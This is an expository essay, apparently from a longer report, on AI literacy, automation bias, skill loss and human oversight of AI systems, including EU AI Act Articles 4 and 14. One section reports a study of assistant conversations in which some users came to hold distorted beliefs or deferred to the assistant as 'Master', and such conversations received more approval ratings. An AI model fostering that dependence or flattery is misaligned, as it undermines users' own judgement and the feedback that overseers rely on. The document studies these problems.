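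Programming knowledge mostly helped students recognise good advice. Students with more of it rejected right advice less often (a correlation of −0.44), but nothing the researchers measured beforehand predicted who would accept wrong advice. With 50 students, a correlation weaker than about 0.28 would not have been statistically significant, so knowledge may still have given some protection. The students also rated their own knowledge, perhaps inaccurately. Those who accepted the most wrong advice trusted the chatbot more afterwards and were more satisfied with it, perhaps because they never noticed the mistakes.

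A course on AI can't replace lessons in history or programming. Looking things up makes up for some missing knowledge, but a pupil who searches for "who fired first at Lexington" has already realised that this part of the answer is doubtful, and she still has to understand what she finds.

Subject knowledge affects whether checking is worthwhile. If a user's catch rate falls from 80% to 30% because she is out of practice, the check on a ten-hour risk saves 3.6 minutes on average instead of 9.6. Since each check takes five minutes, it now makes sense for her to stop checking, which gives her even less practice.

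### Does using AI weaken the skill?

Evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. They compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with 648 performed without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, the type of growth they most want to remove, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

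A six-point drop is large, and the doctors were experienced. But the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not, and the patients may have differed. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, so tiredness or hurry could explain some of the drop. The result justifies a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence about how fast skills fade in other jobs.

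Learners who rely on AI may never acquire the skill at all. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In four 90-minute maths sessions, some pupils practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints written with their teachers' help, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint version by 127%. When the pupils then took an exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only books and notes. Those who had used the hint version did about as well as the books-and-notes group.

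Even fifteen minutes with AI can affect how well people work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), American adults worked through fraction problems, and some of the adults had GPT-5 in a sidebar until the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, which removed mainly weak solvers who had no AI to help them. A second experiment, with 585 people, based exclusions on a test taken beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

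People in that experiment who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the less motivated may have been the ones who asked for answers. Fifteen minutes is also too short to erode a skill that people have had since school. The experiments do show that people got less practice and that some made less effort, which would matter if it happened every day.

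Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,686 papers for the November edition of the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). Only 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous edition, 201 used randomised trials or similar designs intended to measure cause and effect, and 32 of those met the standard.

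Students in these papers generally learned more when they used AI to explain or practise something than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently. On one American maths platform, students began spending less time on problems they could paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to paste. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the problems of the kind they could paste. By contrast, when 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic with either AI or traditional sources, those who used AI knew more about it both immediately afterwards and a week later.

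The review is less useful to schools on how to design a chatbot for learning. Bastani's result suggests that the chatbot should withhold answers, but in a trial with 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation at once did better afterwards than those who got hints first. Making college students attempt a task before they could use AI brought no significant gain in learning, although one trial with 42 students found that it made them rate the AI as less credible. A school might still want pupils to answer first because doing so shows them what to check, but it shouldn't promise parents better marks. Most of the new studies took place outside schools, and none of the evidence shows whether gains last.

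Readers have reason to be suspicious of more positive summaries. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that each pooled many studies of AI in education. All 39 had reached a positive conclusion, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

### Which skills can lapse

People can sometimes lose a skill without being worse off. Few can still use a slide rule or work out a square root by hand, but this rarely matters because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong. Practice also takes time, and a school that kept teaching every skill AI can replace would have too little left for the new skills its pupils need.

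The checking rule gives a rough estimate of how much practice is worthwhile. Suppose someone relies on an AI system for 200 answers a year, each with a 2% chance of an error that would take her ten hours to fix. If she catches 80% of errors, each five-minute check saves her an average of 4.6 minutes after subtracting the time spent checking, or about 15 hours over the year. If her catch rate fell to 30%, checking would take more time than it saved. She could therefore spend up to 15 hours a year on practice that prevents this decline without losing time overall. The practice would also help her on days when the system is down and she has to do the work alone.

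Keeping the skill matters less if a colleague or a separate program can catch the same errors. It matters more if errors leave no trace, or if the user would need the skill again before having time to relearn it.

| Skill | What happens if it lapses | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long division by hand | Any other calculator can confirm the answer | No |
| Estimating roughly how big an answer should be | Nobody notices a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose | Yes |
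| Formatting a bibliography | A reader spots the mistake, and fixing it takes minutes | No |
| Judging whether a source supports a claim | Real sources that don't say what the chatbot claims get through | Yes |
| Finding growths in the bowel without AI | A growth that the AI also misses stays in the patient | Yes |

This reasoning applies to people who already have the skill. An accountant who stops doing long division can relearn it in an afternoon, and she keeps the sense of number that it gave her. A nine-year-old who never learns it may not develop that sense, and she can't yet tell which skills she will need later. Schools should therefore let fewer skills go than workplaces do. (Which skills a whole society needs for overseeing AI is a separate question.)

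People keep a skill by using it, so the obvious method is to do some of the work without AI. But this can harm people who depend on the result. A doctor who switches off a helpful system to practise may miss a growth that it would have caught. Doctors could instead practise on recorded examinations whose findings are already known. Recordings also make it easier to tell whether a skill is slipping. If a doctor normally finds adenomas in a quarter of patients, that rate can move by 12 percentage points over 50 live examinations by chance alone, which would hide a drop twice as large as the Polish one.

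## What human oversight requires of overseers and the public

Governments that use AI systems for serious decisions often promise that a person will have the final say. Suppose a city uses one to assess claims for housing benefit, and Nadia, a caseworker, has to approve or overrule its 200 recommendations a day. Reading a claimant's file properly takes 12 minutes, so in an eight-hour day she can review at most 40 claims, and she can do little more than sign off on the other 160. Training in critical thinking can't solve this problem, because reading all 200 files properly would take 40 hours.

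### More than a signature

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer can do this only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an office that ignores her objections.
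- Epistemic access: she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve. She doesn't have to know everything.
- Self-control: she can choose a course of action and carry it out, which means being awake, free to act and able to keep her mind on the job.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises a university's admissions system, and overrules it whenever it ranks a Black applicant highly, may have everything else on this list.

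Sterz and colleagues hold that power, knowledge and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who also has good intentions. By the same reasoning, the city can't fairly blame Nadia for a wrong refusal when she had only 2.4 minutes to notice it.

The conditions for oversight also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash. The experiment measured participants' perceptions rather than their actual knowledge, but an employer who wants attentive overseers still has reason to give them meaningful choices.

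Teaching contributes something to every condition, and it is never enough:

| Condition | What teaching can give Nadia | What only the city or the law can give her |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Practice in overruling the system and reporting faults | The authority to overrule it, and colleagues who act when she does |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge of benefit law and of the claims the system tends to get wrong | The claimant's documents, up-to-date error rates and 12 minutes |
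| Self-control | The habit of noticing when her attention drifts | Breaks, varied work and enough staff |
| Fitting intentions | An understanding of what a wrong refusal does to a family | Targets that don't reward her for agreeing quickly |

Overseers' intentions are the condition that employers can most easily undermine by accident. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them. If she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict. Requiring overseers to explain their decisions can also backfire. If Nadia has to file a report only when she overrules the system, she can avoid the paperwork by agreeing with it. The city could instead ask for her reasons on a random sample of claims, including approvals.

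*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, recommends making oversight work less dull by giving overseers a stimulating task, some autonomy and a contribution they can see is meaningful. It concedes that good job design may not stop someone with bad intentions.

### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act makes oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, which include many that help authorities decide on public benefits. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page obliges providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

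- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

Sterz and colleagues find that the list covers power and knowledge fairly well but hardly touches intentions. They also note that it mentions the system's output but not its input. If the benefit system used last year's payslip, Nadia could interpret its recommendation correctly and still refuse someone who qualifies.

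The article names only one psychological bias, automation bias. Sterz and colleagues find this odd, since tiredness, overconfidence and many other factors also affect overseers. A bigger difficulty is that being "aware" of automation bias doesn't always prevent it. An overseer can describe the bias accurately and still show it minutes later. Some of the engineering students in the spacecraft experiments followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning to check.

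It is also unclear how an inspector would test whether overseers are aware of the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains hard to set standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise the bias. An inspector could learn more by planting wrong recommendations among real ones and counting how many the overseers stop.

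There is still time to work this out. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The official technical standards are late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. (The Act deals with AI literacy separately, in Article 4.)

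### Can people do the job at all?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that overseers can do what oversight policies require. He surveyed 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it.

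An authority can technically comply with many rules against solely automated decisions by adding a signature like Nadia's. Real discretion is better in theory, but people often use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial, and judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. As for meaningful input, Green finds little evidence that explanations help people spot an algorithm's errors. He also cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that staff face "an impossible task" when they must check a machine that their organisation installed because it outperforms them.

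Effective oversight is hard but possible. Someone less accurate than a system can still improve on its results if she is selective enough about when to overrule it. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. In the spacecraft simulations, practice with failures also sharply reduced mistakes.

Green also argues that oversight rules make doubtful systems look safe and leave the blame with frontline staff, a criticism that applies however good the overseers are. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet by the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better teaching might have prevented this arrest, because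 an investigator who knew that figure should have treated a match as weak evidence. But it would not have answered the question Green wants asked, which is why the city was using such a system.

Before an agency could use an algorithm, he would require it to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm, and then get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018.

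### Why rare errors defeat vigilance

As a system improves, its overseers tend to check it less. Sterz and colleagues point out that turning one's attention elsewhere is rational when a system works well. If nothing bad happens for a while, people can slip into what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

But suppose Nadia never tires or daydreams. Rare errors would still get past her. Give her a d-prime of 2.12, the discernment that learners had after the imaginary lesson Y, and let her set her threshold so as to make as few mistakes as possible:

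| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones she stops | Right ones she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 51% | 2% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | almost none |

Her discernment is the same in every row. When errors are rare, even a suspicious recommendation is probably right, so she is correct to accept most of the suspicious ones, and as a result she accepts nearly all the errors.

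The city could tell her that missing an error is much worse than rejecting a sound recommendation. If she treats it as 99 times worse when 1% of recommendations are wrong, she again stops 86% of the errors, but she also rejects 14% of the sound recommendations. In 10,000 claims she would stop about 86 errors and 1,430 sound recommendations, and somebody would have to rework them all. Overseers will not stay this vigilant for long unless the authority pays for those hours.

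Planted errors help keep reviewers attentive and show how many errors they miss. Airport X-ray machines do this with screeners by inserting pictures of fake weapons into images of real bags. If one in 1,000 real recommendations is wrong, Nadia will see 40 errors in 200 working days, and nobody will know how many she missed. With four planted errors a day, the city could count how many of 40 she caught after two weeks. It would have to remove the planted cases before sending letters to claimants.

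A system can also refer only its uncertain cases to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that will contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people who chose from such sets were more accurate than people who chose freely. The risk is that nobody sees the errors the system makes when it is confident, so a person should also review a random sample of the decisions it makes alone.

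### The operator, the auditor and the citizen

Nadia sees one claim at a time, so she can't detect faults that only show up across many claims. Suppose the system gets 100 of 10,000 claims wrong, and 54 of those errors affect the 600 claimants who are self-employed. The system's error rate is 9% for them and about 0.5% for everyone else. Among her 200 claims a day, Nadia sees roughly one error affecting a self-employed claimant, which looks like bad luck.

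An auditor could find the pattern in an afternoon by sorting the errors by type of claimant. She needs statistics, knowledge of benefit law, the city's records and the right to publish her findings, rather than quick reactions or a stop button. She also needs to be able to make someone fix the system, which she can't do if her report goes only to the company that sold it.

The city has refused Tomas's claim, but he knows that the payslip in his file is from a month when he worked double shifts. He can correct this only if the city tells him what it based the decision on and gives him time to appeal to someone who can change it. Green warns that a right to human review puts the burden on people after the harm has happened, and many of them lack the means or knowledge to use it. A school can teach Tomas how an appeal works, but it can't give him the time or an adviser to pursue one.

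At the next election, Tomas also votes on whether the city should use such a system at all. To decide, he has to weigh mostly second-hand evidence about thousands of people he has never met.

### Eleven judges

If everyone consults the same system, they lose something that no individual would notice. Imagine eleven people who each judge a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, and the chance of that is

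Σ (from *k* = 6 to 11) C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11−*k*) ≈ 92%

If all eleven defer to a system that is right 90% of the time, each becomes a much better judge, but the group is now right only 90% of the time. The same happens if only six defer, because six is a majority.

An independent panel is useful mainly because it makes the system's errors visible. This matters more than the two percentage points of accuracy lost when everyone defers, which may seem small for the price of eleven salaries. The panel and the system would disagree on about 16 questions in 100, and the system would be wrong on nine of those. Anyone who looked into the disagreements would find nine of the system's ten errors. When everyone defers, there are no disagreements, so all ten stay hidden. The city could get this benefit without putting eleven people on every claim by having a panel judge 100 claims a month without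 seeing the system's recommendations.

Shared errors also fall repeatedly on the same people. If someone who deserves a job applies to eleven employers that decide independently, each right 70% of the time, all eleven would wrongly reject that person in about one case in 560,000. If all eleven use the same system, and it is right 90% of the time, this would happen in one case in ten.

Human errors are correlated too. Judges go to the same law schools, interviewers share prejudices, and the errors behind the harsher treatment of Black defendants are related. A little correlation is enough to cancel the panel's advantage. Suppose all eleven members make the same judgement for the same reason on one question in ten, and are right on 70% of those questions. The majority's accuracy then falls to 90%, the same as the system's. So the case for independence is weak when the humans resemble one another,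 and strongest when they differ from one another and from the system in what they know.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, when a high-risk system identifies someone by biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate. Separate verification matters because if each person independently misses 20% of false matches, both miss only 4%. If the second person simply goes by the first one's verdict, the figure stays close to 20%.

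### Ceding judgement in private

People can also stop judging independently when they use AI at home, where they have no oversight role. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

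Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Signs that the user was severely vulnerable appeared in about one in 300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% on society and culture, and less than 1% on software development.

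Some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges and apparently sent them as written. Others called the assistant "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The researchers saw signs of actual harm less often: in 0.048% of conversations a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% a user had acted in a way that seemed to conflict with their values. The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, since people who regret following advice seldom go back to tell the chatbot.

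Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, and another Claude model did the rating. Its ratings were within one severity level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The study also can't show what people did after their conversations ended. It does not treat deference as harmful in itself. For example, someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is still in control of her life.

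Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. That should worry anyone who hopes users will oversee chatbots through their feedback, particularly since companies use such ratings in training.

A hypothetical case illustrates the citizen's role. A woman values a forest that a developer wants to clear, but she is short of time, so she has an AI assistant write her comment to the authorities. If the draft misstates her position, the authorities receive an opinion that nobody in the town holds. If a thousand neighbours use the same assistant, the authorities may count a thousand separate opinions when there are only a few.

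Teaching may help with some of this. Komissarov teaches his students that AI should not be used for ethical decisions at all. When he compared his course with these findings, he saw that it covered the mistakes people make with AI much more than how they relate to it emotionally. A lesson on invented citations, for example, probably wouldn't help a user who writes "I submit" to a chatbot.

### Making authors explain themselves

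STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted rules to protect understanding in its field. It received about 800 papers in each of the past two years, and its public list for 2027 shows 1,665. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The authors might then be unable to answer basic questions about their own work.

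STOC requires each submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the result and the ideas behind the proof. Its *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides but require them to give the talk themselves. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. The conference also limits authors to five papers each, publishes all submissions under their authors' names, and lets everyone use AI as long as they disclose it.

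The rule separates checking a proof from understanding it, which people used to do together. A computer can check that a proof is right without anyone understanding it, as the Lean programs did for the Riemann hypothesis. STOC wants the understanding as well, because its members have to decide what to work on next and teach others to do it.

A video probably cannot ensure that. An author can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and viewers cannot interrupt a recording to ask why a step is necessary. Ten minutes of live questions would be a better test but much harder to organise. Even watching the videos would take the 99 committee members about seven hours each. The committee calls its policies experiments, and it is too early to know how this one has turned out. A school could use the idea more easily, since a teacher with 25 pupils can ask each of them one question about an essay.

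### Would a few good auditors be enough?

Someone could accept all of this and still conclude that the public needs no special abilities, because checking is skilled work. A hospital can run 300 tests on a chatbot and a patient can't, so it seems better to pay a few excellent auditors and give them automated tools than to expect everyone to check. People already rely on experts to check lifts and drinking water. Even Green's scheme partly supports this view. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, he would let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely on its own, because too much human involvement could make the decisions worse.

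Auditors should do most of the checking for errors, since most people will never audit anything and asking everyone to check everything would waste a great deal of time. But the public needs to be able to interpret audits when auditors disagree. Suppose a city publishes an audit showing that its benefit system is right 99% of the time, and a tenants' group replies that it is wrong for one in eleven self-employed claimants. Both are correct, because the first figure covers all claimants and the second covers only the self-employed. Voters can see this if they know to ask how many people each figure covers and which people they are. Otherwise they will believe whichever side they already liked, and further audits won't help them.

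Auditors also work to a standard that somebody else chose. They can count wrong refusals, but the count doesn't settle whether the city should let software judge housing claims at all, or how many wrong refusals to accept in exchange for a shorter queue. Green's example is facial recognition, whose critics object to police surveillance even when the matches are accurate. Better auditing would make such a system harder to oppose, but it wouldn't answer that objection.

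This reply supports a modest kind of public education. It doesn't show that voters need to know how a neural network works, or that they would use their judgement well. Green wants proof that caseworkers can oversee algorithms before an agency relies on them. But a council meeting can also become a formality, and Green admits that getting strong public participation in such decisions is an open problem.

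### Abilities to preserve

- Operators need to be able to decide a case without the system's recommendation. They should do so regularly, since the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that even experienced doctors may get worse at unaided work.
- Operators also need to know how to stop the system and keep the service running by hand while it is off.
- Auditors must be able to build a set of test cases whose right answers don't come from the system under test, and to find out which groups of people its errors fall on.
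- Researchers and other experts who publish work done with AI should be able to explain it and answer questions about it without the AI's help.
- Someone contesting a decision needs to work out which fact about her is wrong, and to find the person with the power to correct it.
- Voters have to be able to ask who paid for an audit, what it counted and whom it left out, and to keep the question of whether a system works apart from the question of whether they want it.

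## Judging AI literacy curricula and laws

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills that people, including overseers, auditors and voters, need to use, judge and question AI systems. Since 2024, governments and international bodies have published several rules and frameworks for teaching it. Nearly all of them have critical thinking as a stated goal, but some would mainly produce records of who attended training, or increase the number of people using AI.

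Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does the document state when to rely on AI and when not to? "Use AI responsibly" is no help to someone with an answer in front of her.
2. Does it require practice on real errors?
3. Does it test what learners do with right and wrong answers, as opposed to what they know or how confident they feel?
4. Can learners question the use of AI itself, and conclude that a task is better done without it?

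A curriculum or law that does none of this encourages compliance if it requires proof of training, and enthusiasm if it gives people plenty of practice in using AI but none in catching its mistakes or turning it down.

### The EU's literacy duty

Article 3(56) of the EU's AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people "to make an informed deployment of AI systems" and to become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harm. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the definition in full on its guidance page *AI literacy*. The definition dates from 2024, and lawmakers did not change it when they amended the Act in 2026.

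EU lawmakers did change Article 4, which turns the definition into a duty. The original version obliged providers and deployers (the organisations that make AI systems and those that use them) to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). A November 2025 proposal would have replaced this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is a compromise under which organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not "guarantee any specific level" of it in anyone. The new wording has applied since 27 July 2026, the date that the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives for the whole package.

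The duty does badly on the four questions. Organisations must take account of their staff's experience and of the people on whom they use the system, which at least points towards training for a particular job. But the article doesn't cover when to rely on AI, practice with errors or tests of behaviour, and it gives employees no way to ask whether the system should be used at all.

Suppose two insurers use the same AI system to summarise claims. One gives its staff an hour's talk about the system, adapted to their jobs, and keeps a record of who attended. The other has its staff check 40 old summaries, eight of which contain errors, and counts the errors they miss and the correct summaries they reject. Both insurers have probably met their legal duty. Even if the first insurer's staff accepted nearly every wrong summary, that alone would not put it in breach, because the law sets no level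 that staff must reach.

The amendment weakened the duty less than the change of verb suggests, because nobody had defined a "sufficient" level and the old text didn't require a test. Lawmakers justified the change by saying that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small ones most. That is a fair reason to ask little of a bakery that uses AI to plan its shifts, but a poor reason to ask no more of a hospital. However, the Act's separate rules on human oversight, such as Article 14, will require more of organisations with high-risk systems from December 2027.

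Guidance could still fill some of the gap. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends that organisations keep records, regularly evaluate whether their training has met its goals, and repeat it when their AI systems change, though it requires no certificate or standard course. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives. One example that included a count of missed errors would probably improve people's judgement more than the article itself.

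The definition also includes "affected persons", such as Tomas, whose housing claim the city refused because of an unusual payslip, but the duty in Article 4 covers only staff and others who operate AI systems on an organisation's behalf. The city therefore has to train Nadia, the caseworker, but no one is required to train Tomas.

### Voluntary frameworks for workers and pupils

The U.S. Department of Labor's *AI Literacy Framework* lists five areas workers should learn: understanding AI's principles, exploring its uses, directing it effectively, evaluating its output and using it responsibly. The covering notice, dated 13 February, describes the framework as "voluntary guidance" for training programmes (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026). The notice went to state workforce agencies, colleges and job centres, among others.

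The framework warns workers that AI can be confidently wrong and tells them to verify results and "avoid overreliance". It gives much less guidance on which results to verify. A worker who took it literally would cross-check every factual claim, which takes more effort than it saves when errors are rare or easy to fix.

The best idea in the U.S. Department of Labor's AI literacy framework is that workers should start with tasks they already do, such as drafting emails or summarising reports, and compare the AI's version with how they would have done it. People are better at catching mistakes in work they know. The department also suggests that training providers include exercises that build judgement about AI output. Girdley's *U.S. Department of Labor Issues Framework for AI Literacy* lists learning by experience and learning in context among the framework's seven principles for delivering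 courses. None of these recommendations specifies that the practice material should contain errors, so a course built entirely on tasks that AI does well would satisfy them.

The department wants "measurable" gains in AI skill and leaves programmes to choose the measure. Its approach to the fourth question is clearest when it tells workers who fear for their jobs that AI literacy can help them work effectively alongside AI and advance their careers. That may be true, but the advice doesn't help a worker ask whether her employer's plan is a good one, which she might reasonably want to know.

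UNESCO's *AI competency framework for students* (2024), also voluntary, has the opposite emphasis. Its 12 competencies fall into four strands, each progressing from understanding to applying to creating. The first strand, "human-centred mindset", begins with human agency and ends with citizenship. Before pupils design an AI system, they are supposed to consider whether anyone should use AI for the problem at all, on legal, ethical and practical grounds. Countries have to write their own lessons and tests, so a ministry could adopt all 12 competencies without any pupil deciding whether to believe a particular AI answer.

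| | EU AI Act, Articles 3(56) and 4 | US Department of Labor | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Definition 2024, duty amended July 2026 | February 2026 | September 2024 |
| Status | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| States when to rely | No | Only in general terms | Only in general terms |
| Requires practice on real errors | No | Suggests practice, not errors | No |
| Tests behaviour | No | Leaves it to programmes | Leaves it to countries |
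| Lets learners question AI's use | No | Hardly | Yes |

The AI Act is the only binding text of the three and the least detailed, partly because a law for every organisation in the EU has to leave out details that a framework can include. As a result, a parent or patient who hears that an organisation complies with the Act learns almost nothing about the judgement of the people who work there.

### What pupils do in class

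Official texts can differ a lot from lessons. Two 2026 reviews by Krone and Ginster, which Haritz and colleagues summarise, looked at activities for teaching schoolchildren about machine learning. The first sorted them by the pupil's role. A "user" works with a finished model, a "machine" acts out the steps of the algorithm, and a "creator" designs a model or changes it substantially. Of 89 activities on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, 69 kept pupils in the user role. Pupils got to be creators in 17 and machines in eight. (These add up to more than 89 because some activities involved more than one role.)

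Haritz and colleagues take this as support for ICE-T, their framework in which pupils go on to modify and make models. The figure is weaker evidence about whether pupils learn when to trust AI. Ms Dunn's pupils only used a chatbot, but they learned when to believe it by checking its answers against the town archive and counting the mistakes. A pupil who trains her own classifier to tell cats from dogs might not learn this. To judge these activities on trust, a reviewer would have to know how many of the 69 included wrong output and something to check it against.

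The second review is more directly relevant to the fourth question. It covered 133 activities and recorded whether pupils looked at an algorithm from a technical or a societal point of view. Four activities, about 3%, combined the two. Pupils might learn in computing class how a face recognition system finds a match and discuss wrongful arrests in citizenship class, without anyone connecting the system's error rate to the arrests. They could then explain the system or object to it, but they would struggle to say what would have to change to resolve their objection.

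### Who writes the courses and who pays

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union with 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy is meant to train 400,000 teachers over five years, and the union says it is taking part so that teachers have a say in how AI enters their classrooms. Anthropic has also published a free course, *AI Fluency*, written with two academics, which is meant to help people work with AI effectively, efficiently, ethically and safely. Google offers a classroom game, AI Quests, in which pupils use AI on problems such as forecasting floods. *AI Literacy Review*, a monthly round-up (Kennedy, 2026), lists the game alongside a partnership between public libraries and Microsoft.

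Governments help distribute such material. The U.S. Department of Labor notes that many companies have signed a White House pledge to provide free AI education and plans to work with them to reach American workers.

AI companies have advantages as teachers. They learn a new version's weaknesses before anyone else because they test it and see millions of conversations. They can rewrite a lesson the week a model changes, and they can afford to give it away. A school that refused all company material might end up teaching students about failures that newer models no longer have.

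These companies also earn more when people use AI more. A company can act on that interest without lying, through its choice of examples. Flood forecasting is a real success, but a child who plays through several real successes will come away with an accurate belief about each and an inflated one about AI in general. Training on a company's own product also creates customers, as free software for schools does. On Taylor's system-based account of indoctrination, everything a pupil hears matters, including whether the same company supplies the chatbot, the lesson about it and the teacher's training.

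Independence from AI companies doesn't guarantee quality. Kennedy's round-up includes a warning to chief executives from Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, that some AI courses for executives may be "snake oil". A curriculum developed with the companies' involvement isn't necessarily a sales pitch. CodeAI, formerly Code.org, whose largest donors have included Microsoft, Google and Amazon, helped to develop the European Commission and OECD's framework for schools. *Your AILit Framework is Here!*, an article by Rostan drafted with AI agents, also credits CodeAI with managing the framework's drafting. Yet the framework includes a lesson in which pupils study how chatbots use streak counts and flattery to keep people hooked.

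A school can therefore accept the money and still decide who does what. The most useful thing a company could provide is error counts for the current version, which only it has, broken down by type of question and including the types that make the product look bad. Teachers should choose the examples and set the test. If a supplier offers slides but won't provide or permit error counts, the school can infer that the slides are marketing.

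### Training for work or for citizenship

The American framework is mainly about jobs. It promises workers productivity and promotion, and is intended to help reindustrialise the country. The preamble to the EU's Act includes a civic purpose, "to enable democratic control" of AI. Tench (2026), in *Agency-Centered Framework for AI Literacy*, from Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving, goes further in that direction. Tench argues that people need to understand the business models behind AI and be clear about their own values, as well as know how AI works and how to use it.

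Critics underrate job training. It deals with particular tasks, and people can only calibrate their trust on particular tasks. A payroll clerk who learns that her firm's assistant misreads overtime rules in one case out of six knows to check its overtime calculations. Reading chapters on neural networks and Big Tech may not enable a citizen to judge a single answer. Employers also have records they can use to grade a test, and they lose money when staff misjudge the assistant's answers.

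Job-oriented programmes can be misjudged when the right decision is not to use AI. Suppose a clerk finds that checking the assistant takes her longer than doing the payroll herself, so she stops using it. She has shown excellent judgement, but if her employer measures the course by how many people use the assistant, she counts as a failure. Anyone assessing a job-oriented programme should ask how someone like her would be counted.

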